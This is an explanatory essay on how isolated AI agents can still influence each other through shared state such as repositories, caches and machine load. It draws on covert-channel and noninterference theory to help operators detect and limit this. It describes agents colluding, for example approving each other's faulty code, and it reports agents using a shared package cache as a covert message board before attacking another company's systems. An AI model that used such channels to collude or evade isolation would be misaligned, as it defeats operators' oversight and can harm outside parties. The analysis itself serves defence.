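# Whether AI agents can cooperate usefully without a shared channel

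## Messages, shared state and channels

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in steps, with tools such as a file editor, a command line or a web browser. Operators often run several agents at once and sometimes want to keep them from influencing each other, for instance to get independent answers or to stop them from jointly pursuing a plan that nobody approved. The obvious precaution is to give the agents no tool for messaging each other.

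Two coding agents that cannot message each other can still affect each other's work through a shared repository, which stores a software project's files and their history. If one agent renames a function and saves the change, the other can fetch the latest files, find the new name and update its own code to match. The question is whether the ban on messages limits what the two can do together.

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, published early in 2026, describes a larger version of this arrangement. Sixteen copies of Claude, the language model made by Carlini's employer, Anthropic, worked on a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions. The agents had no messaging tool and no supervising agent. Each worked on its own copy of the code and sent finished changes to a common repository. To claim a task, an agent wrote a small text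 file into a folder called current_tasks. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control software forced the later one to pick another. After nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000, the agents had a 100,000-line compiler that could build the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, though it still relied on an existing compiler for one early step of booting on ordinary PCs.

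The lack of a messaging tool hardly restricted these agents. Carlini told them to keep progress files up to date, because every session began with no memory of earlier ones, and an agent that can write a progress file for its successor can write more or less anything in it. The agents still had shared state, which is anything that one agent can change and another can observe. Examples include a repository, a cache, a job queue, and the load on a machine that two programs use.

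### Termites and robots

Biologists called cooperation through shared state "stigmergy" long before there were AI agents. Theraulaz and Bonabeau's *A Brief History of Stigmergy* traces the term to a puzzle about social insects, each of which seems to work as if it were alone although the colony's work looks organised. Some scientists, among them the American entomologist William Morton Wheeler, treated the colony as an organism with its own laws. The French biologist Étienne Rabaud argued instead that each insect simply responds to its surroundings, so the "collective" work is only the sum of individual work.

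In 1959, Pierre-Paul Grassé, a French zoologist who studied how termites rebuild damaged nests, proposed an explanation that falls between these positions. When a termite adds material, the change in the structure triggers the next building action, by the same termite or another. Grassé called this stigmergy, from Greek words for a goad and for work. He wrote that "the worker does not direct his work, but is guided by it," as translated in Stigmergic Systems' *Introduction to stigmergy*, which reprints a text by the roboticists Owen Holland and Chris Melhuish.

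In the simplest account, termites can build arches without a plan and without telling one another where to build. They drop balls of mud at random, each carrying a trace of pheromone, and are more likely to drop the next ball where they sense pheromone from earlier ones, so small heaps become columns. Pheromone drifting from neighbouring columns biases the building towards them, until the tops meet in arches.

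An experiment on a solitary wasp shows that the work itself can take the place of a plan. The wasp builds a mud funnel over its nest in five stages, and completing each stage prompts it to start the next. Theraulaz and Bonabeau describe how a researcher named Smith made a round hole in the neck of a funnel after the third stage. The wasp inspected the damage several times and then built a second funnel on top of the first, because the hole resembled the nest entrance where funnels normally start. An animal that works this way keeps no record of its progress, so in a social species, as Holland and Melhuish point out, a different animal can carry out each step.

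Later authors widened the term "stigmergy" to cover any lasting change in the surroundings that affects later behaviour, such as the scent trails of ants. Heylighen, in *Stigmergy*, adds Wikipedia, where a reader can correct a mistake without knowing who made it. For language-model agents, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists shared documents, code repositories, annotations and task queues as examples.

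Termites do have other ways of influencing each other, so they make an untidy test of what shared state can do alone. Robots are cleaner, because the builder knows exactly what they can sense. In the mid-1990s Beckers, Holland and Deneubourg, in *From Local Actions to Global Tasks*, put between one and five small wheeled robots into a square arena, 2.5 metres on a side, with 81 pucks spread over it in a grid. The robots had no radio or infrared link, no information about their position and no instruction about where to put anything. Each followed three rules:

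- Drive straight ahead, pushing along any pucks that slide into the gripper.
- On sensing a wall or another robot, turn away through a random angle.
- When the gripper meets the resistance of three or more pucks, back off for one second, leaving them behind, and turn through a random angle.

The pucks ended up in a single pile at every group size, even though a robot's switch responded the same way to three pucks as to thirty. A robot removes pucks from a pile only when it grazes the edge. If it hits the pile more directly, it leaves whatever it was carrying. A larger pile is a wider target, so its chance of gaining pucks grows roughly with its radius, while its chance of losing them falls slightly. Large piles therefore grow while small ones shrink. Each robot responds to what the others did earlier, but only through the positions of the pucks.

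The average time to finish fell with each robot added up to three, then rose with four and five. Beckers and colleagues ran only three trials for each group size, so the exact optimum is uncertain. The slowdown came from encounters between robots, which increased faster than the number of robots when counted over twenty minutes. Each encounter occupied two robots for about four seconds. Going from three robots to four added just over 100 encounters, which used up more than 13 of the 20 minutes of work that the fourth robot contributed. Robots that turned away from each other near a pile also sometimes broke it up.

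Coding agents run into a similar problem. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin describes how Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, had agents of equal status divide up work through one shared file, with a lock so that only one could change it at a time. Twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three and spent most of their time waiting. Carlini's 16 agents got stuck on the Linux kernel because they all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. He got them moving again by having an existing compiler build most of the kernel, chosen at random, so that different agents faced different bugs. These are engineers' reports, not controlled experiments, but it is far from obvious that a messaging tool would have solved either problem. Cursor's agents could already all write to the same file, and waiting for their turn to do so slowed them down.

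### Lampson's confinement problem

Computer security researchers approached shared state as something to prevent. The founding text, Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), describes a program, the customer, that hands data to another program, the service, which somebody else owns. The data might be a firm's accounts, and the service a program that works out its tax. The customer needs the result, but the service must not pass the accounts on to its owner. Lampson asked how to run an arbitrary service so that it cannot leak the customer's data.

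Forbidding the service to send messages is an obvious step, and Lampson's list of possible leaks shows how little it achieves:

- The service remembers the data and hands it over the next time its owner calls.
- It writes the data into a permanent file in the owner's directory, or into a temporary file that the owner can read before the service finishes.
- It sends a message through the system's ordinary facility for communication between programs.
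- It encodes the data in the bill, of which the owner must get a copy.
- It opens and closes a file that the owner can also try to open. Many systems refuse to let one program write a file while another is reading it, so the owner learns from the refusal whether the service has the file open.
- It varies how heavily it uses the processor or the disk, and a program of the owner's observes that the whole machine is running faster or slower.

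The last two, file locks and the slowdown of a busy machine, are surprising because the service does not put the data anywhere the owner can read. Locks exist to protect files from damage, and nobody designed the slowdown as a feature.

Lampson first considered total isolation, in which a confined program may not call any other program. This would work but is impractical, because even a routine request to the operating system counts as a call. His alternative was masking, in which the customer decides what goes into each channel. For example, the customer can calculate the bill, and the service can accept or refuse it. To mask the load on the machine, the operating system would have to slow the service down or generate pointless disk activity until the load matched the pattern the customer had specified. Lampson conceded that this might be inefficient and that a customer who can tolerate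 some leakage might prefer to limit how much the channel can carry. He also doubted that anyone could rigorously find every channel in even a moderately complex system.

In Lampson's setting, the service is the customer's adversary, whereas two coding agents in one repository may both be doing exactly what their operator wants. The mechanics are the same in both cases. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) applies Lampson's setting to AI agents.

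### What counts as a covert channel

For agents, a channel is any path by which one agent's choices change what another agent observes, even if nobody meant it for communication. Lampson sorted his examples into storage channels (files and locks), legitimate channels (a bill) and covert channels, which are paths "not intended for information transfer at all", such as the load on the system.

Millen's *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis* notes that specialists later came to call storage channels covert as well, and to treat messages hidden inside permitted communication as a separate subject, information hiding. Millen learned from experience that a system can obey its access rules and still contain a covert channel. He had just correctly proved that an operating-system kernel followed the standard rules on who may read and write what, when its designer explained that a program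 with access to secrets could use up the disk quota and that a program without such access could detect this.

Gligor (1993), in *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, instead adopts the US Defense Department's definition, under which a covert channel transfers information in a way that violates the system's security policy. The same path can therefore be covert in one organisation and permitted in another. Young, in *Covert Channels and Non-Interference*, a set of university course slides, finds a definition by policy violation alone too broad to be useful and requires that the channel use resources that were not designed for communication between programs. Young's definition suits AI agents better, since their operators often have no written policy for a channel to violate. Under it, a repository shared by two coding agents is an ordinary channel, because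 the agents are supposed to read each other's code there, while the speed of the server on which both run their tests is a covert one.

Most researchers distinguish storage channels from timing channels. In a storage channel, the information is stored in the system's state, and the receiver needs no clock to read it. Young's example is a program that cannot open the files in a directory but can list their names. Another program creates a file there called either 0bit or 1bit, and the listing reveals which. A timing channel conveys information through the timing of events. On an old IBM system, two programs took turns on the processor, and each could use its whole turn or give it up immediately. The other program could detect which by checking the clock when its own turn came.

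Some cases fit neither description well. Suppose one program reads from track 140 or track 160 of a disk, and another then asks for tracks 139 and 161. The disk serves the nearer track first, so the order of the two answers reveals which track the first program read. The position of the disk arm is a kind of stored state, but the second program can observe it only through the order of events. Wray (1992) questioned the whole division because some channels do not clearly belong to either class. The distinction is still useful to someone trying to separate agents, because removing shared files and hiding the clock address different channels.

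### Bits and capacity

Whether a channel exists and how much it can carry are separate matters. The unit for the latter is the bit: the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely beforehand. Mutual information, written I(X; Y), is the number of bits that someone learns about X, on average, by looking at Y. Let X be what one agent writes and Y what another agent reads. The capacity of the channel between them is

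C = max I(X; Y)

where the maximum runs over every way in which the writer could spread its choices, such as writing one thing half the time and another thing the other half. The result is in bits per use, and multiplying by the number of uses per second gives a rate. Capacity matters because it marks a limit: with suitable coding, a sender can get information through at any rate below it with as few errors as it likes, and at no rate above it. Lampson relied on this when he observed that the load channel works however slight the effect on the machine, provided the effect is not zero. A faint signal only makes the channel slower.

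The claim files in Carlini's repository are an example. One agent either creates the file parse_if_statement.txt in the folder of current tasks or does not, and a second agent checks whether it is there. If the file exists half the time and the check is never wrong, each check removes exactly one bit of uncertainty, so the mutual information is one bit. Any other frequency gives less. If the file existed nine times out of ten, the second agent could usually guess the answer, and a check would provide only about 0.47 bits on average. The capacity is therefore one bit per check.

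If the writer can create or delete the file before each check, eight checks carry eight bits, enough to pick out one of 256 possibilities. Checking again before the writer has had a chance to change the file adds nothing. If an unrelated program also creates and deletes the file, so that the reader gets the wrong answer a random 11% of the time, the capacity drops to about half a bit per check. At 50%, the capacity is zero, because the reader would do as well by tossing a coin. The aim of noninterference, the requirement that nothing one agent does should change anything another agent observes, is a capacity of zero.

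A file can convey far more than its own existence. Young asks students why the sender does not put the whole message in the file's name. If the receiver can open the file, the sender can convey even more, since a note of 1,000 characters, at eight bits each, can hold up to 8,000 bits. A messaging tool would add very little capacity compared with that of a code base of 100,000 lines.

A signal also has to mean the same thing to both sides, which requires a convention. In the directory example, the two programs must agree beforehand on what 0bit and 1bit mean, and they need some way of taking turns. In Carlini's set-up, the convention was that a file in the folder of current tasks meant an agent was already working on that task.

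### Cooperation, coordination and collusion

A channel's capacity is the same whether agents use it for coordination, cooperation or collusion, so these terms need separate definitions. The organisation researchers Thomas Malone and Kevin Crowston define coordination as managing dependencies between activities. Two agents that avoid claiming the same task are coordinating. Agents cooperate when their actions jointly produce a result that serves the task they were given, such as a working compiler. Collusion is cooperation towards an end that the people who deployed the agents did not authorise. Two agents that approve each other's faulty code so that both can finish early are colluding.

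In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave each of four agents a short piece of arithmetic and access to a scratch store for intermediate results. All four shared the same store, but their instructions never mentioned other agents. Two of the agents each held half of one calculation and needed the other's half to finish it. In two independently built versions of the experiment, both members of this pair submitted the right answer in 49 and 47 of 50 runs. When each agent instead had a private store with an identical interface, the pair never did so in 50 runs of either version.

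The other two agents had self-contained tasks. In one run, both saved their results under the same name, so the later number replaced the earlier one. The agent that had saved first looked up its result, found 77 instead of the 52 it had stored, judged the 77 to be wrong and submitted 52. Information had passed from one agent to the other, but the agents had no dependency to manage and produced no joint result, so this was neither coordination nor cooperation.

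The pair in the experiment did not collude, since they only did the sum they had been given. In July 2026, by contrast, agents in OpenAI's supposedly isolated test environments used a shared package cache as a message board, and hundreds of them then attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The scratch store and the package cache are similar mechanisms, in which programs leave items under names that other programs can look up. An operator who knew only the capacity of each could not have told which group was planning an attack.

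## Why state that one agent writes and another reads is a channel

The scratch store and the package cache both passed information between agents that had no messaging tool. A short argument shows that any shared state can do this if it meets two conditions:

1. Agent A can put the state into at least two conditions.
2. What agent B observes differs between them.
3. Therefore A can send B information by choosing the condition.

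A folder that A can read but not change fails the first premise. A log that A writes fails the second if B never sees the log or anything that depends on it. In a real system, the second premise is harder to check because the effect of A's action may pass through several other programs before it reaches B.

### The purge test

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, gave a test that ignores the route and looks only at the two ends. They describe a system as a state machine, which has a set of states, commands that move it from one state to another, and an output that each user sees in each state. To test whether A affects B, take any history of commands, delete all of A's, and compare what B sees after the full history with what B sees after the shortened one. Later authors call the deletion a purge. A does not interfere with B if

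out(w, B) = out(purge(w), B)

for every history w, where out(w, B) is what B sees after w, and purge(w) is w without A's commands. This is noninterference.

Suppose a machine holds a single number, starting at zero. Both agents can add one to it, and B can read it. If A adds, B adds, and A adds again, B reads 3. Without A's commands, B adds once and reads 1. The outputs differ, and a single mismatch is enough for the machine to fail.

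If each agent instead has its own counter and B can read only its own, B reads 1 after both the full history and the purged one. A machine passes only if the outputs match for every history, so a single match proves little. If B could see only whether a shared counter was odd or even, this history would also produce a match, since 3 and 1 are both odd, but a single addition by A would change what B sees. Separate counters pass because only B's additions change B's count, and the purge never removes those.

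Finally, the separate counters could share a quota of ten, so that the machine rejects any addition that would take their total above ten. If A adds ten times, B's addition then fails and B reads 0, whereas B would read 1 without A's commands. The shared quota lets A affect what B reads, even though the counters look private.

Nobody can check every history one at a time. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, sets out a way round this, called unwinding. The analyst sorts the machine's states into groups that are supposed to look the same to B, and then checks three things about single steps:

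- B gets the same output in every state of a group.
- No command of A's moves the machine from one group to another.
- A command of B's, given in two states of the same group, leads to states that are again in the same group.

A machine passes for every history exactly when some grouping satisfies all three conditions. For the separate counters, the groups are the values of B's count. The quota breaks the third condition, because when B's count is zero, B's next addition sometimes works and sometimes fails.

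Rushby also connected the test with access permissions. If no agent can alter a storage location that another can observe, and the permissions correctly describe what each command reads and changes, no agent interferes with another. The reverse is not true, because a location that A can alter and B can observe is harmless if A can only write the value already there. This is why the argument's first premise requires at least two conditions.

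Noninterference is a strict requirement. In Goguen and Meseguer's example, a file does not exist at the start. If one user's ability to create, write and delete the file does not interfere with a second user, the system will always tell the second user that the file does not exist, whatever the first has done. Carlini's agents could not have claimed tasks under that rule.

### From a failed test to a capacity

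The purge test gives a yes or a no, while capacity is a number of bits. In *Covert Channel Capacity* (1987), Millen connected the two by treating the state machine as a channel in Claude Shannon's theory of communication. Millen calls the period between two of B's observations a trial. Everything A does during a trial counts as one input, B's next observation is the output, and whatever other users do in the meantime is noise.

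He proved that if A does not interfere with B, and A's commands are statistically independent of everyone else's, the mutual information between A's input and B's observation is zero. Without independence, A and a third user might be following the same script, and B could learn about A by watching the third user.

For a deterministic system, in which the same history always produces the same output, the converse has a short proof. If the test fails, there is a history after which what B sees depends on whether A's commands are included. Suppose everyone else's commands stay the same, and A either issues its commands or does nothing. B can then tell which A chose. If A chooses each option with equal probability, B learns one bit, so the capacity is not zero.

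Mestel (2019), in *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems*, gives the general rule that the capacity of a deterministic system is the logarithm of the number of different outputs A can cause B to see, when B chooses its commands to maximize that number. If A can add anything from 0 to 7 to a shared counter before B reads it, B can see eight different values, so the capacity is three bits. Mestel measures information by how much it improves B's best guess, but for deterministic systems the maximum is the same as for mutual information. Clark and Hunt, in *Non-Interference for Deterministic Interactive Programs*, showed that a test of deterministic programs can leave out agents that adapt their commands to what they have already seen, without changing the result.

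The converse depends on holding the other users' commands fixed, and Millen's own example shows why. His machine has two states, 0 and 1. Each of three users can flip it from one to the other, and B sees the current state. The machine fails the purge test, because one flip by A changes what B sees. If B knows how often the others have flipped it, B can work out whether A flipped it an odd or even number of times, which is one bit per trial. But if the third user flips it or leaves it alone on the toss of a fair coin that B cannot see, B learns nothing about A. In general the capacity is

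C = 1 − H(q), where H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

and q is the probability that the other users' flips cancel out. Millen therefore calls noninterference pessimistic, since it assumes that B may know or control everything the other users do. That is a sensible assumption for someone trying to separate agents, because the third user may well be another agent working with B.

A system can also fail the test without letting information flow at a steady rate. Suppose A can raise a flag once and never lower it. If B checks the flag 1,000 times, A can raise it before any one of those checks or not at all, which gives 1,001 possibilities, or just under 10 bits. If A could lower the flag again between checks, the same 1,000 checks could carry 1,000 bits. Mestel proved that in every deterministic system with a finite number of states, the total information grows either with the logarithm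 of the running time or in proportion to it. An efficient algorithm can tell which. Mestel regards logarithmic growth as safe and proportional growth as dangerous.

### What changes when the system is random

A random system can give different outputs after the same history, so comparing one output with another no longer settles anything. An early alternative was nondeducibility, which David Sutherland proposed in 1986. Under it, information flows from A to B only if B can rule out something that A might have done. McLean (1990), in *Security Models and Information Flow*, writes the condition for no flow as

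p(H) > 0 and p(L) > 0 together imply p(H | L) > 0

where H is what A did and L is what B saw. In words, whatever B sees, everything A could have done remains possible.

In a deterministic system with just these two users, nondeducibility and noninterference give the same verdict. They give different verdicts in an example from Purdue University's lecture slides *Noninterference and Nondeducibility*. A writes letters into a file, and B can ask for the letter at any position. If A has written nothing there, the system returns a random letter. The system passes nondeducibility because, whatever B reads, A might not have written anything yet. But if A fills the file with a sentence, B reads exactly that sentence. With 26 equally likely letters, this channel carries 4.7 bits per letter without error. B can't rule out that the sentence appeared by chance, but the odds against 20 random letters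 matching a 20-letter sentence are about 2 × 10²⁸ to one.

Sometimes the purge test is too strict and nondeducibility gives the right answer. In another of Purdue's examples, A sends a message one bit at a time and a third user, C, sends random bits. B sees a 1 when the two bits differ and a 0 when they match. The system fails the purge test, but if C's bits are fair coin tosses, B learns nothing, so nondeducibility correctly passes it. Nondeducibility also passes the system if 99% of C's bits are 0, even though B can then read A's message with only 1% of the bits wrong. The capacity in that case is 1 − H(0.99), or about 0.92 bits per bit sent, by the same arithmetic as for Millen's machine.

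Even fair coin tosses protect the message only if A cannot see them in advance. If A can, it flips its own bit whenever C's bit is 1, and B receives the message perfectly. In *A Comparison of Semantic Models for Noninterference*, van der Meyden and Zhang (2008) recount a similar result by Wittbold and Johnson, in which a system passes a form of nondeducibility even though the sender can control what the receiver sees by following a suitable strategy.

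For random systems, then, the test has to compare probabilities. A has no channel to B only if A's actions don't change the probability of anything B might see.

McLean adds that a channel needs a causal link as well as a statistical one. He imagines a system that copies every entry a user makes into a secret audit log before it appears in the user's own file. Anyone who saw the log could predict the file, but the log does not affect the file, since both come from the user's entry. Nondeducibility cannot even show which way information went, because whenever something B sees rules out an action by A, that action also rules out B seeing it.

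Two copies of a model may give matching answers because they had the same training, even if neither can read what the other writes. Rerunning one agent with the other's actions removed helps to distinguish shared training from a channel, but counting how often they agree does not.

### Influence through a filter

Operators often want A to influence B, but only through something that checks what passes. Rushby's example is a device that encrypts messages before they go out on a network. Messages enter on the Red side and leave on the Black side. Their contents must go through an encryption unit, while their headers, which the network must read, go through a bypass. Red may influence both the encryption unit and the bypass, and both may influence Black, but Red may not influence Black directly. Such a policy is called intransitive because letting Red influence the bypass and the bypass influence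 Black does not imply that Red may influence Black directly.

Every working version of this device fails the ordinary purge test, because the messages that leave it depend on those that entered. Haigh and Young's revised test deletes only those of A's actions that no permitted intermediary has had a chance to pass on.

Suppose a filter publishes the shared counter's current value, and B can read only the published number. A adds one, the filter publishes, A adds one again, and B reads 1. The revised purge keeps A's first addition, because the filter acted after it, and deletes the second. B still reads 1, so the system passes. If B could read the counter itself, it would see 2 with the full history and 1 after the purge, and the system would fail.

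The filter in this example publishes whatever number it finds, and the system still passes. Rushby notes that specifying what the intermediaries must do is "a separate problem". *Using Architecture to Reason about Information Security* (2014) takes up that problem by giving each permitted path a function that limits what may travel along it. The policy allows both extremes. Without a limit, a component may pass on all the information it has, while in an example from *Complexity and Unwinding for Intransitive Noninterference* (2013), the observer learns only whether a certain action has ever happened.

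Some designs for AI agents have this structure. In *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026), each agent sees only its own part of a data store, and the definition of an agent doesn't allow for messages from other agents. But if agent B proposes a change to a field that agent A can also see, and a "meta-agent" commits it, A will find the new value the next time it runs. This rule doesn't limit what the value contains, so if the field holds free text, B can use it to send A a message.

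### Listing the shared state

To apply any of these tests, an operator first has to know what the agents share. In 1983 the computer scientist Richard Kemmerer published a method for working this out, called the shared resource matrix. Its rows are attributes of shared things, such as a file's size or whether the file exists, and its columns are the operations a program can carry out. The analyst writes R in a cell if the operation reveals something about the attribute and M if the operation can modify the attribute.

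For current agents the columns are easy to name. According to *CoAgent* (2026), agents observe and change shared files, database tables, documents and online services only through tool calls. Two coding agents with private folders on the same server might have a matrix like this:

| Shared attribute | Write a file | Install a package | Run the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free disk space | R, M | R, M | |
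| Packages in the common cache | | R, M | |
| Load on the processor | M | M | R, M |

Writing a file uses disk space and fails if none is left, so the first cell has both M and R. Installing a package adds it to the cache, and is faster if the package is already there. The tests use the processor and take longer when it is busy. A row is a possible channel if one agent can carry out an operation marked M and the other an operation marked R. All three rows in this example qualify, even though neither agent can open the other's files.

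Kemmerer's method also traces indirect paths. If an operation reads one attribute and uses it to set another, anyone who can read the second can learn about the first. The analyst adds an R for each such path until none remain. For a storage channel, Kemmerer also requires that the sender can change the attribute, that the receiver can detect the change, and that the two have some way to put their actions in the right order. A timing channel also needs a clock or another time reference.

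The matrix can include only attributes that appear in the analyst's description of the system. If the description covers only files and folders, the matrix has no row for the position of a disk arm. Rushby gives an example from the Bell–LaPadula model, a standard set of rules about which users may read and write which files. The model's own tables of permissions were not among the objects it protected, and two operations in a published version let information leak through them. File names are also easy to miss, and McLean suggests treating the set of all file names as an object. Goguen and Meseguer's definition has the same limit. They assume that the output function covers everything users see, but acknowledge that users may also get information in ways outside the system.

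The operations in the matrix's columns are harder to list for agents. A tool that only reads one named file has few effects, but a command line can start any program on the machine, so "run a command" stands for an unlimited number of operations. A matrix is therefore useful for finding channels that nobody had considered, but much weaker as evidence that none are left.

### Objections

Real shared state is noisy. Caches expire, other programs come and go, and a slow test run could have a dozen causes. This noise lowers the channel's capacity, but it removes the channel only if B's observations have exactly the same probabilities whatever A does. In Millen's machine, a third user whose flips cancel out 51% of the time instead of 50% leaves a capacity of about 0.0003 bits per trial. B would need at least about 3,500 trials to learn one bit, which is just under an hour at one trial a second.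 That may be slow enough to ignore for some purposes, but showing this requires an estimate of the rate.

The argument also does not require A to intend to signal anything, because information can pass without intention. Abrahamsson and colleagues describe a case where intention seems to have been absent. In one successful run, an agent saved its half of the calculation with the remark that the other half "has not been supplied, so I will save the known intermediate result". The experiment does not establish that either agent meant to tell the other anything. Intention does matter when an operator has to decide whether agents were colluding.

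The objection that B does not know the code is stronger, since a signal is useless without a shared convention. The agent that looked up its own 52 and found 77 could not interpret the number, because the other agent had used the same name, eighth_term, for a different sequence. The pair that succeeded also had no chance to agree on names, but the operator had unintentionally given them a code by calling the two halves C_A and C_B in their task descriptions. The agents used those names for their entries, so each knew what to look for.

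An operator also cannot conclude that agents have no code, or that their signals are harmless, just because nobody outside can read them. Schroeder de Witt argues that outsiders generally cannot predict or reproduce the conventions that learning agents develop. This is an argument about what is possible, and it includes no measurement of how often agents develop such conventions unprompted.

The last objection, which is correct, is that agents may not use a channel they have. When Abrahamsson and colleagues' instructions included the ordinary advice to "check your workspace again before submitting", agents running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra read an entry written by another agent in all 50 runs. Without that advice, they did so in 1 run of 50, because they looked at the store once at the start, when it was empty, and did not look again after their partners had written to it. The second version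 of the experiment gave the same two figures. The store and what it could carry were the same throughout. *CoAgent* explains that an early look can mislead an agent for the rest of its task because the agent keeps treating a value in its record of its work as current even if the original has changed.

An operator can use the purge test and the matrix to find out what agents could do, but has to observe the agents to find out what they are doing. An operator who needs a guarantee has to deal with the possible channel, because very small differences can determine whether agents use it. Across both versions of the experiment, 501 runs had another agent's entry visible when an agent looked, and agents read such an entry in 493 of those runs.

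## Which kinds of cooperation need a channel

Shared state gives agents a channel they can use to cooperate, but agents can also produce a useful result together when none of them affects what another observes. Isolating agents therefore does not necessarily end all cooperation, wanted or unwanted, and signs of cooperation between isolated agents do not prove that there is a leak.

### Work divided in advance

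Suppose an operator wants 100 files translated from one programming language into another. Agents A and B each get a full copy of the files, a private folder for their results, and a rule that A translates the odd-numbered files and B the even-numbered ones. When both finish, the operator combines the translations. The agents have cooperated, since their actions jointly produced what the operator asked for. But B would have seen the same things if A had done nothing, so the arrangement passes the purge test.

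The rule is a common cause, something fixed before the agents separate that correlates their actions without any message. It gives every file exactly one translator. Carlini's agents achieved much the same result by using a channel, their claim files.

A channel lets the agents adjust their plan as they work. Suppose each file takes a minute, except for ten difficult ones that take 11 minutes each and all have even numbers. A finishes after 50 minutes and B after 150. If A could see which files were left and take some of them, both could finish after about 100 minutes. The fixed rule also doesn't cover what to do if A crashes, or if B's files have to use a name that A makes up along the way. The operator can prevent some of these problems by shuffling the files or settling the names beforehand, but only those that somebody has foreseen.

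### Merging and voting

Agents can also attempt the same task separately and have a third party combine the results. If five agents answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority answer is right about 84% of the time. Each agent has a channel to whoever counts the votes, but the agents have no channel to each other as long as the counter sends nothing back.

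If the third party can check answers, for instance by running tests on a program, one good attempt is enough. The chance that at least one of the five succeeds is 1 − 0.3⁵, or 99.8%.

Both figures depend on the agents' errors being independent. If all five agents always made the same mistakes, the majority would be right 70% of the time, no better than a single agent. Copies of one model probably fall somewhere in between, since shared training can lead them to the same wrong answer. A channel could easily make them share more errors. If B reads A's answer and copies it, B's vote adds nothing. So for this kind of cooperation, isolating the agents helps them do the task.

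### Schelling's meeting-place problem

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described asking people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York City if the two had no arrangement and could not communicate. A majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Choices like these, which stand out to everyone involved, are called focal points. The common cause of the matching choices is what both people already know about the city and when people usually meet.

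Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, tested whether language models can do this too. They took 28 multiple-choice questions from an earlier experiment with around 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. One question offers Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening. The instructions came in three versions:

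- "Pick" asks only for a choice and mentions no partner.
- "Guess" asks what a partner will choose.
- "Coordinate" rewards both partners if they choose the same option, and neither if they don't.

The main analysis covers seven models whose weights are public, from the Llama, Qwen and GPT-oss families. Each model answered each question 90 times, 30 times in each of three random orders of the options. The score is the chance that two randomly drawn answers match, multiplied by the number of options. With five options, random choice gives a score of 1, and perfect agreement gives 5. These are the averages for people and for two of the model families:

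| City and instruction | People | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham, coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

It is unclear whether people did better than the models on Nottingham once the instructions mentioned a partner. Aharon and colleagues write that people clearly did, but in their own figures for each model family, Llama is ahead of people and Qwen is almost level with them.

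People agreed much more often when asked to "coordinate" than when asked to "pick" with no mention of a partner. The models agreed nearly as often on "pick" as on "coordinate", which suggests that most of their agreement came from similar training and little from thinking about the other player. Giving the GPT-oss models more room to reason did not improve their scores, and sometimes lowered them.

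Some of the agreement may also reflect the order of the options rather than their salience. The larger GPT-oss model often produced an elaborate rationale and then chose the first option in the list. If the three orders began with different options, a model that always chose the first one would score between 1.6 and 1.7 on a five-option question, whatever the options were.

A hint in the instructions can make models' answers match much more often. On the question about days and times, people overwhelmingly chose Saturday night when they had a partner in mind, while the models split between two answers. When told to choose as someone from Nottingham would, the models nearly always chose Saturday night and scored 4.74, which means two randomly drawn answers matched about 95% of the time. An operator who gives two isolated agents the same instructions gives their choices a common cause, possibly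 without meaning to.

The cause has to be common, though. Different answers stood out to people and to the larger GPT-oss model, so when Aharon and colleagues mixed the two groups' answers, the "coordinate" score fell below that of people alone, by 0.54 in Amsterdam and 0.87 in Nottingham.

They also tested a game in which two players have to agree on how to divide disks of different values on a board. Each player secretly assigns every disk to one of the two. If they agree on a disk, its new owner gets the value. If they disagree, both lose 20% of it. Both can see the board, so "each disk goes to the nearer player" is a natural rule that nobody has to announce. The researchers compared strategies by pairing them with people's recorded choices. Two human players earned a combined 51.5 points over the set of games. Replacing one of them with a language model raised the total to 60.8, and replacing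 one with the nearest-player rule raised it to 65.6. Two players who each claimed every disk lost a combined 41.6. Without communicating, the model divided the disks better than people did, though not quite as well as the rule.

An operator cannot remove focal points by closing channels because, as Schroeder de Witt points out, shared salience uses no channel capacity. This also matters for collusion. If two isolated reviewers run on the same model and both tend to approve the same kind of faulty code, their approvals will match even though neither has influenced the other. Whether to call that collusion or a shared flaw depends on what the agents were aiming at, but isolating them does not prevent it in either case.

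### What does need a channel

In all these cases, no agent has to act on what another agent learned or did after they separated. B can translate the even-numbered files without knowing how the odd-numbered ones are going, and a voter does not need to see the other votes. Someone who goes to Grand Central Station at noon relies on what they knew before the problem came up.

Suppose one of two servers fails, each with equal probability. Only A can see which one, and only B can restart a server. If B learns nothing from A, B will pick the right server half the time, whatever its strategy. Neither a plan made beforehand nor a shared random seed helps. The seed can make A and B name the same server every time, but it was fixed before the failure and is unrelated to which server failed.

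To put this generally, let K be the thing that only A knows, C everything fixed before the agents separated, and Y everything B observes afterwards. Saying that only A knows K means that K can affect Y only through A's actions. B chooses what to do on the basis of C and Y, perhaps with the help of a coin toss that is independent of K. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose A does not interfere with B. Then nothing A does changes the probabilities of what B observes.
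2. K could affect B's observations only through A's actions, so those probabilities are the same for every value of K. In symbols, p(Y | K, C) = p(Y | C).
3. B acts only on C, Y and perhaps its coin toss, so for a given C, the probabilities of its actions are also the same for every value of K.
4. B is therefore not responding to K, and can do no better than it would with a strategy that ignores K.

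The corrected claim is therefore that if B does better by responding to something only A knows, B's observations must depend on A, so noninterference fails.

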